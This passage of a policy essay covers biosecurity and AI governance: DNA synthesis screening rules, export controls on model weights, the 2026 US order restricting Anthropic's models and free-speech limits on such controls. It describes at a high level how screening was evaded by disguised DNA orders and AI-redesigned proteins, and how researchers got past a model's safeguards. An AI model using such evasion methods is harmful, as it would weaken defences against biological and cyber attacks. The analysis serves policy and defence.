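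In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screened sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. The threshold was due to fall to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. But on 5 May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He also wanted to extend screening to research without federal money, which accounts for an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens.

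The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy. It was published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that also works on biological threats. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

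Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but warned that parts of it are vague and that it does not deal properly with a buyer who spreads orders across several suppliers.

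The policy regulates the buyers who are least likely to be attackers. A university virologist with a government grant must now use a certified supplier, but Eric can buy from any supplier. He would face the new checks only if his supplier applied them to every customer. Many suppliers may do so for convenience, but NTI points out that they are not required to.

Two bills in Congress would close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* in January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. The maximum penalties would be $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A bipartisan House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee.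 Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January, and NTI is already urging the next Congress to combine them.

The European Commission proposed a broader rule in December 2025 as part of a European Biotech Act. It would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Health ministers first debated it in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. In August 2026 ministers were considering a change in the law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

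| | Who must screen or buy screened DNA | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their custom | In force by stages until October 2027 |
| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA there | Proposed |
| Britain | Nobody, as the guidance is voluntary | Ministers considering a law |

The cost of a general rule looks modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that put the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of an attack. Large synthesis companies have asked for the law themselves, which is perhaps more telling. Gammack complains that screening costs money and delays orders, and that a competitor who skips it may win the sale.

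### How well screening works

Researchers at MIT tested the screening system by ordering DNA fragments of the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. They invented an organisation that had no laboratory and used simple methods to disguise the orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the genome. These suppliers included 12 of the 13 IGSC members in the test, all of which had promised to screen orders.

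Someone would still have had to join the fragments and produce a working virus from them, and most of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed at much simpler versions of those tasks. But the test is strong evidence that customer checks at the time were inadequate, since an invented organisation passed nearly all of them. It also exposed a structural weakness, which is that a supplier normally sees only the orders it receives. The Senate bill would have suppliers look for suspicious combinations of orders across companies without revealing their customers' secrets. The signatories of the June letter want records kept so that investigators can trace a dangerous product back to orders that looked harmless individually.

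A second weakness comes from AI. Software that looks for resemblance to known threats can miss a protein that does the same thing with a different sequence, and AI design tools are good at finding such alternatives. Microsoft researchers tested this with colleagues from DNA companies and biosecurity groups in a study published in Science in October 2025. Microsoft calls the work the Paraphrase Project because redesigning a protein this way is like rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

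The team used freely available design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, as computer files, and ran them through four screening programs. Results varied widely, and the weakest program let most of the altered versions through. Developers then repaired three of the programs. Afterwards the programs caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions that the team thought most likely to work. The developers shipped the repairs before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

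Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful. The share of attackers who would succeed could be higher than the 3 per cent miss rate, because a design tool can produce thousands of candidates and an attacker needs only one. It could also be lower, because the attacker would have to find out in a laboratory which candidates work, and every refused order could bring an investigation. The more lasting lesson is that screening software now needs regular repair, like other security software. Zakaria and colleagues report that even the updated programs vary in how well they handle harder cases.

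The problem will grow as AI designs move further from anything in nature. In August 2026 Science published a study in which scientists from Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and may be useful in medicine. But a database of known threats is of limited help in screening a genome that has never existed, so developers are trying to make software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles.

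### Suppliers who do not screen

Better screening software helps only if companies use it, and only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria and colleagues. The gap is smaller by market share, because IGSC members are mostly large companies and serve roughly 80 per cent of the market, but an attacker could use a small supplier. China has about a third of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. It has no national rule on screening, though large Chinese firms such as BGI have joined the IGSC.

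American rules have some effect abroad. According to Mehta and Hopkins, buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 per cent of purchases, so foreign suppliers that want their business have an incentive to comply. That incentive is weaker under the November policy than it would be under a law covering every American buyer.

Screening may not have to be universal. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the share of suppliers that must screen at roughly 80 per cent, provided that attackers cannot tell which ones do. If four in five suppliers screen effectively, a buyer who picks one at random has a one in five chance of avoiding a check. A buyer who needs three suppliers, also picked at random, has about a 1 in 125 chance of avoiding all checks. But a buyer who knows which suppliers do not screen is almost certain to avoid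 them. The November policy makes this secrecy harder to maintain, because honest researchers need to know which suppliers have a certificate. Attackers would still have some doubt, since an uncertified company may also screen.

### Benchtop machines, laboratories and robots

A scientist can avoid suppliers by owning a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA in the laboratory. Today's machines are better at short pieces than long ones, but they are improving. Under the November policy, a new machine sold to a federally funded laboratory may run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does nothing about the many machines already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but does not require it, as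 王 reports.

Gronvall also observes that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Dangerous bacteria and viruses exist in nature and in research collections, so governments must also guard those collections. In 1995 a white supremacist in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail from a respected American supplier. Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous germs, and it tightened the rules in 2002 after somebody posted anthrax to journalists and senators, infecting 22 people and killing five. American laboratories must now register before holding any listed germs or toxins, and their staff must pass an FBI security check. These rules protect less against insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax came from a scientist at an Army laboratory who was allowed to work with it.

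The immunology researcher who commented on Smith's essay thought that tight government control of high-containment laboratories would stop Eric. It would probably stop him from using one, but a private American laboratory that takes no federal money and declares no listed germs needs no general federal biosafety licence. A government that relies on controlling laboratories also needs to know where they are. In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed laboratory inside, with samples labelled as dangerous pathogens. The operators seem to have been selling medical tests, and no evidence has emerged that they were making a weapon. Mehta and Hopkins report that federal agents have since found another illegal laboratory near Las Vegas.

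In Smith's story, Eric gets somebody else's laboratory to do the work. Cloud laboratories already sell scientists a similar service, in which robots carry out instructions that the scientists write in code. A model can write those instructions too. Ball knew in 2024 that GPT-4 had run experiments in such facilities, and he wanted them to have strong security.

In a much larger experiment, announced early in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper recipe for making a standard test protein. The model proposed mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. Hindustan Times reports that the cost of ingredients fell by about 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein.

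People still had to keep the laboratory running. The task also suited robots well because it consisted of mixing liquids and measuring one number, whereas growing a virus involves living cells, which go wrong in many ways. But the model chose the experiments and the robots did the pipetting, so nobody needed manual skill for those steps.

Automation also makes a new check possible, because a cloud laboratory has an owner, a list of customers and a record of every command, and it can refuse a job as a DNA supplier can. A co-founder of Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the first such companies, signed the June letter, but the letter covers DNA orders and synthesis machines, not experiments run for remote customers. Ball's proposal for identity checks would fill that gap as long as the robots stay in a few large companies. Cheap robots that anyone can buy would be much harder to supervise.

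### The record of chemical controls

Governments have four decades of experience restricting the ingredients of chemical weapons. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using poison gas against Iran, and Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. The next year Australia brought together a group of exporting countries, which still coordinate their export licences for dozens of these chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists. The strictest rules apply to nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and the lightest to ones that industry makes in bulk. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

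Controls on chemical weapons have also failed. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. It had bought the ingredients through its own companies, which looked like ordinary businesses, as did the invented organisation in the influenza test. Syria joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and handed over its declared stocks, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had since dropped chlorine. Chlorine is less deadly than sarin, but water companies everywhere need it, so no government could stop a country from obtaining it.

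The illegal drug trade provides the clearest numbers. In 1995 American agents closed two companies that supplied more than half the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from about 90 to 20 per cent, and related hospital admissions halved. But the price returned to normal within four months and the purity largely recovered within 18 months, because producers found other sources.

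The comparison with methamphetamine is probably too pessimistic for biology. Thousands of people made methamphetamine for profit and could learn from one another, whereas very few people want to start an epidemic, and a single suspicious purchase may expose them. Still, chemical controls have worked best on substances with few legitimate uses and few sellers. DNA has very many legitimate uses, so a screening rule has to distinguish between orders rather than restrict the product.

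### How much the physical layer can carry

Ball was right about the main point, because a good check on DNA orders works whether the buyer's design came from Claude, an open-weight model, a library or their own head, and nobody has to predict what next year's models will be able to do. It may be the most useful control against a novice like Eric. The critic in Noahpinion was also right to look for such a step, but wrong to suppose that governments already guard it well. The United States started to require verified screening only last month, and only for some buyers.

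AI is also weakening the chokepoint that Ball wants to rely on. Design tools make dangerous sequences harder to recognise, and models that direct robots reduce the need for trained laboratory workers. Measures such as better screening software and checks on the customers of cloud laboratories can partly address these problems, but they cost money and must be updated as AI improves. Even the Senate bill's sponsors describe screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a more comprehensive approach. Screening also does little to stop a state weapons programme, which can own its synthesis machines and switch off any checks in them.

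Other harms, such as cyberattacks or fraud that uses an AI imitation of a relative's voice, have no such chokepoint. Ball made his argument only about biological and chemical weapons, not about AI in general, and he accepted that standards for AI models could be useful in cybersecurity, medicine and finance.

Many biosecurity researchers favour controlling both AI models and DNA. Zakaria and colleagues compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that a danger that passes through one slice will probably be stopped by the next. The research organisation RAND also thinks no single safeguard is enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends both universal DNA screening and enforceable safeguards in leading AI models.

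The layers also protect one another. A model that refuses to help disguise a dangerous sequence makes the supplier's screening software more reliable, and a supplier that checks its customers limits the damage if somebody gets round the model's refusals. But the layers work well together only if they have different weaknesses. An attacker who uses an open-weight model without safeguards and can choose the least strict supplier in the least strict country may get past several layers at once.

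Ball could accept all this and still object to particular layers, because a safeguard's burdens can outweigh its benefits. These burdens vary widely. Screening takes a DNA company a little time and money on each order. A developer that blocks some biology questions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, inconveniences honest biologists. Removing open-weight models and scientific data from the internet would burden nearly everyone and probably would not work.

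## Controlling information: model weights, access, outputs and training data

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government barred foreigners everywhere from using two of Anthropic's models without a licence. So the critic who commented on Smith's essay was wrong to write that governments don't restrict information, even when it is an AI model. The most drastic form of information control is deleting open-weight models from the internet, which Ball thought would take something like China's Great Firewall. A government can also act at four other points.

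| Point of control | What needs permission | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sending the model's file abroad | Anyone who holds the file |
| Access | Using a model that stays on its developer's computers | The developer |
| Outputs | Giving certain answers to certain people | Probably the developer |
| Training data | Obtaining certain datasets | Whoever holds the data |

### An American control that nobody enforced

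In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the list of dual-use goods, as entry 4E091. That is about as much computation as 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in four months at full speed. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and officials would normally have refused one for countries outside a short list of allies. National Law Review points out that the control also covered weights trained abroad if the data centre relied on American chips.

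The entry did not apply to published weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send one copy to a bank in Brazil, but not to post the same file publicly online. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for this. Export law usually exempts published information because a licence serves no purpose once anyone can get the information without one. The exemption makes less sense for weights that a company has not yet published, because a government's last chance to prevent their spread is before publication.

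The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. The Commerce Department's export control office, BIS, removed 4E091, the control on model weights, in the November 2026 rule on renting chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). So there is no record of how the control would have worked. Its main effect would probably have been on where companies keep copies of their models, because running a model in a foreign data centre means sending the weights there. It would have done little about theft, because it relied on people applying for licences before they moved the weights.

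### China's draft

China is considering a similar control. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November and required companies to register any export of these technologies from the day it was published.

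For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, the source code and the main training methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model is covered if it meets any of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the same figure as in 4E091
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights
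- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations, on measures such as performance, safety or amount of use.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had met the first condition, and the largest had used only about a fifth of that computation. But four had more than 2 trillion parameters. A rule of thumb for estimating training computation shows how a model can be so large and still fall below the first threshold:

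operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of tokens

One of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only about 95 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word). Assuming Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. A model of the same size that used every parameter for each token would need about 5.8 × 10²⁶. Chinese developers have fewer good chips than American developers and often choose designs that need less computation, so a rule based on computation alone would miss their best models.

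The other two conditions also have weaknesses. A developer can build a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters, and the draft does not name a body to decide which models are in the top ten.

How a foreign customer gets the model matters as much as the model's size. The answers China's Ministry of Commerce gave reporters, published in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), depend on whether the restricted technology itself moves from China to another country.

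| What happens to a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| A foreign customer receives the weights and runs them | Export that needs a licence |
| The Chinese company runs it on its own servers abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| The developer publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
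| The weights are already public | Outside the rule |

China would therefore let a foreign intelligence agency use its best models online, as long as the agency did not receive the model weights. This is a sensible way to protect Chinese companies' technology, but it does much less to prevent misuse. Yet the ministry's stated reasons include keeping AI that writes malicious code away from hostile groups, and the draft would ban exports of some such technology outright.

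Automatic licences would also leave developers free to publish weights, at least for now. An analyst quoted in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) thinks it is unclear what the fast procedure will mean in practice. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public weights gives developers a reason to release large models before the rule is final.

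### The order to Anthropic

The US government took almost the opposite approach in June, when it restricted the use of models whose weights were not being transferred. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept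 its other models available.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said this made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

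Anthropic called the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order didn't keep this particular ability from anyone. The tests were Anthropic's own, and officials could still reasonably worry that someone who had got past one safeguard would get past others. But according to the company, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also examined the safeguards and found them very strong.

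On 26 June Lutnick exempted listed American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but he set no definite criteria for deciding either.

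### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. BIS can do this by private letter, without public consultation. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a licence requirement that covers every foreigner in the world, regardless of nationality or occupation.

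Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. American law treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An engineer who gave Fable's weights to a foreign colleague would probably be making one. An ordinary user, however, receives answers and never sees the weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology. The remote access bill before Congress also supports this reading.

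The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If access allows a rival to copy some of a model's abilities, a user receives a little of the technology with each answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the reply weak. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat with Fable a deemed export.

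An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the order ended a week later. By then, members of Congress had asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires. Rozenshtein thought that the government had at least a plausible legal framework, but that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government meant to switch models on and off.

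Control of access has a practical advantage over the other kinds of information control, because a developer can apply or reverse it within hours. It can also admit some users and exclude others. But the June order sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Smith's teenager, Eric, is an American, the order would not have applied to him, and Anthropic would have kept him off Fable only because it could not tell him from a foreigner.

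### When an answer is itself controlled

A narrower control would leave the model available and restrict only certain answers. Some lawyers think American law already does this. The Munitions List covers technical data needed to design, make or operate a listed weapon, and the dual-use rules have a similar category. Neither definition mentions who or what produced the information. An article in Just Security argues that a detailed drawing of a missile's guidance system is equally useful to a foreign army whether it came from a stolen file or a chatbot.

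On this view, the exporter is most likely the company that runs the chatbot, since it decides who may use the model and with what safeguards. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if a user bypassed those safeguards.

Models learn mostly from public documents, and both sets of rules exempt public information, but Just Security gives several reasons why the exemption may not apply. A model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, much as Howard Morland did with the hydrogen bomb. The rules for the Munitions List also count information as public only if it was released through certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries and some university research, and a private answer to one user is not a publication.

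Obeying such a rule would be very hard. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document contains controlled data, while a chatbot answers in seconds. The decision also depends on the recipient's nationality and location. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in Texas, and be forbidden to a Russian in Moscow. A chatbot usually has no information about its users beyond what they tell it. If a developer blocked everything that might be controlled, its chatbot would be much less useful to engineers and students, who could switch to Chinese models. Just Security therefore recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and consider what information foreign models already provide.

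The theory does not justify the June order, because Lutnick named two whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

Developers already control outputs voluntarily. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read a conversation and stop the model from responding if the request looks dangerous. The classifiers account for much of the difference between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still gets little of use. The worst failure would be a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody had found one for Fable by the end of June, but Anthropic expects that people eventually will.

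After the dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models really could do the same. With an agreed scale, Lutnick and Anthropic would have had more specific points to argue about.

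### Keeping dangerous data out of training

Classifiers are useless once a user has the weights, because the user can run the model without the classifiers. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In February 2026, biosecurity and AI researchers proposed in the journal Science that governments restrict the most dangerous biological data before anybody trains a model on them. Their scheme has five levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Most data would stay open. The strictest rules would apply to a small share, chiefly measurements of how changes in a dangerous virus's genes affect properties such as how easily it spreads. Scientists with a good reason could still work with these data on secure computers.

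Measurements matter more than gene sequences here because a model learns to design from examples that pair a sequence with a result. Mythos 5.1 designed new RNA sequences this way in the Dyno Therapeutics test. A file that scored versions of a virus by how well they spread between people might let someone do the same with the virus. Such measurements take expensive laboratory work, so few groups produce them, and a government or research funder could deal with those groups directly.

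The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, and the model was poor at tasks involving them. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by training it further on virus sequences from public databases. This was easy because anyone could download the sequences, which is a reason to restrict the most dangerous data at their source.

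Language models may be harder to retrain. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and AISI removed texts about biological threats from a small language model's training data. This did not harm the model's general abilities, and the model resisted considerable further training on the subject. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, so an agent that could search for documents might find the missing information and use it.

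Restricting data hinders vaccine researchers, who want the same measurements, and can do little about data that are already public. It also works less well against a model that can infer what is missing from its training data. Still, it would affect a few specialised laboratories and almost no ordinary users of AI.

China's draft uses training data differently. It would ban the export of models trained on what the government calls "core data" and require licences for many of those trained on "important data", a broad category that covers information whose leak might endanger national security or the economy. The rule could apply even if the data never left China, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). A model would not need a licence if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and it met several other conditions, such as not repeating the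 data in its answers. The rule is meant to protect China's secrets and would not stop developers from training on dangerous data.

### Copies that nobody can recall

All four controls face the objection that somebody will eventually publish an equally capable model, and nobody will be able to recall it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, and thinks export rules can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a popular model, and the people a government worries about most would be the least likely to delete it. Because publication can't be reversed, a developer keeps the choice open only while its weights are private.

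Open-weight models currently trail the best American models by less than a year. In May 2026 CAISI judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading American models. In July it found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about six months old. AISI estimates the gap in computer security alone at four to seven months. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, less than two weeks after announcing the model, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) puts it within one generation of the best American systems. American companies kept their own best weights private throughout this period, so a control on American weights could not have prevented this progress.

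Opponents of such controls often compare weights to encryption software. Until 1996 the United States kept strong encryption on the Munitions List, and companies that wanted to sell abroad usually had to weaken their products. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a strong encryption program that soon spread around the world on the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption too, because the mathematics was public. The weakened versions left customers exposed, and in 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a key of the exportable length in three and a half hours. The government had dropped most of the controls by 2000, after pressure from industry and several defeats in court.

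Published weights resemble PGP in most of these ways. People can copy them for almost nothing and send them across borders unnoticed, and an export ban would mainly hinder those who obey it. Weights are not much like centrifuges, which a country has to build one at a time from parts that other governments can intercept.

The comparison with encryption fits weights less well before publication. One good programmer could write PGP with a computer and some published papers, but producing the weights of a leading model takes a large data centre and a great deal of money. Only a few companies can therefore be the first to release such a model, and a government can find all of them. Encryption also mostly protects its users, whereas a model that attacks computers can harm people who have never used it. The history of encryption is therefore a strong argument against trying to recall a published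 model, but a weaker one against requiring its developer to delay release.

### What delay is worth

Delaying an attacker's access to a capable model is useful only if computer owners repair flaws in the meantime. Suppose, as an invented example, that they repair 10 per cent of the remaining serious flaws each month. After six months, 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, would be left, so an attacker who got the model half a year late would find roughly half as many targets. In the 18 days of the June order, the owners would have repaired only about 6 per cent.

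Defenders also repair flaws faster when they have the best models. The June order took Mythos away from the organisations using it to find and fix flaws, and they had to wait two weeks for an exemption. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accepts that an export control can provide extra time, but argues that comparable models were already appearing elsewhere. Project Glasswing used delay more sensibly, by giving selected defenders an earlier version of Mythos first.

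In biology, much of the time that information controls can buy may already have passed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against biological misuse in May 2025. CAISI estimates that a model anyone can now download matches the later Opus 4.6 overall, though CAISI did not compare the two on biological weapons. The new American rules on made-to-order DNA are not yet fully in force.

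## Whether free-speech law limits these controls

China's ministries can propose licences for model weights and training methods with little fear that a judge will strike them down. American regulators who want to target information face a constitutional obstacle, because the First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". But American courts have never treated all information as protected speech. They have let the government punish people for publishing some kinds of instructions and have upheld bans on sharing some computer files. They have not yet settled whether model weights count as speech.

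### How strictly judges test a rule

A judge first decides whether a rule restricts speech and, if it does, how and why. For example, a town that bans loudspeakers after 10 p.m. restricts speech for a reason unrelated to what anybody says. If the town bans only loudspeakers criticising the mayor, it is restricting speech because of its content and will almost certainly lose in court.

| What the rule does | What the government usually has to show |
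|---|---|
| Restricts something other than speech | A rational reason |
| Burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content ("intermediate scrutiny") | An important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest |
| Singles out speech for its content ("strict scrutiny") | A compelling interest and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary |
| Forbids a publication in advance ("prior restraint") | Grave harm that is nearly certain to follow |

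Judges are most suspicious of prior restraints because the public never sees what the government has stopped. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The 1979 order against The Progressive's article on the hydrogen bomb is a rare case in which a judge thought the government had met that standard. Licensing schemes are also prior restraints, but courts accept some of them if they limit officials' discretion.

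### Encryption code as speech

In the 1990s, when strong encryption was still on the Munitions List, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish the program or his paper about it, and he sued. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts the case in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A district court held that the paper and the program were both speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel gave no opinion on object code, the form that a computer runs.

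The panel's ruling is not binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then allowed Bernstein to post his work, and the dispute ended before those judges could rule.

In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, issued a broader ruling in favour of Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption code on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people can't. But it left a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny and never decided whether the export rules were valid. Neither case produced a lasting ruling that the government may not control the export of code, though people in the technology industry often summarise the two cases as "code is speech".

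In a third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld a ban on distributing it because the law was aimed at what the program did to DVDs. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has also objected to the slogan on the grounds that anything can express information about itself. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

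### Instructions for violence

Ordinary prose can lose protection too, if it helps someone commit a crime. In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her disabled son and his nurse, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual published by Paladin Press. When the victims' families sued, Paladin relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects advocacy of crime unless it is intended to provoke imminent crime and likely to do so. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that step-by-step instructions differ from advocacy, and let the case go to trial. However, Paladin had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals, and it settled before a jury could decide whether that was true. A publisher that denied that intention would have a better defence.

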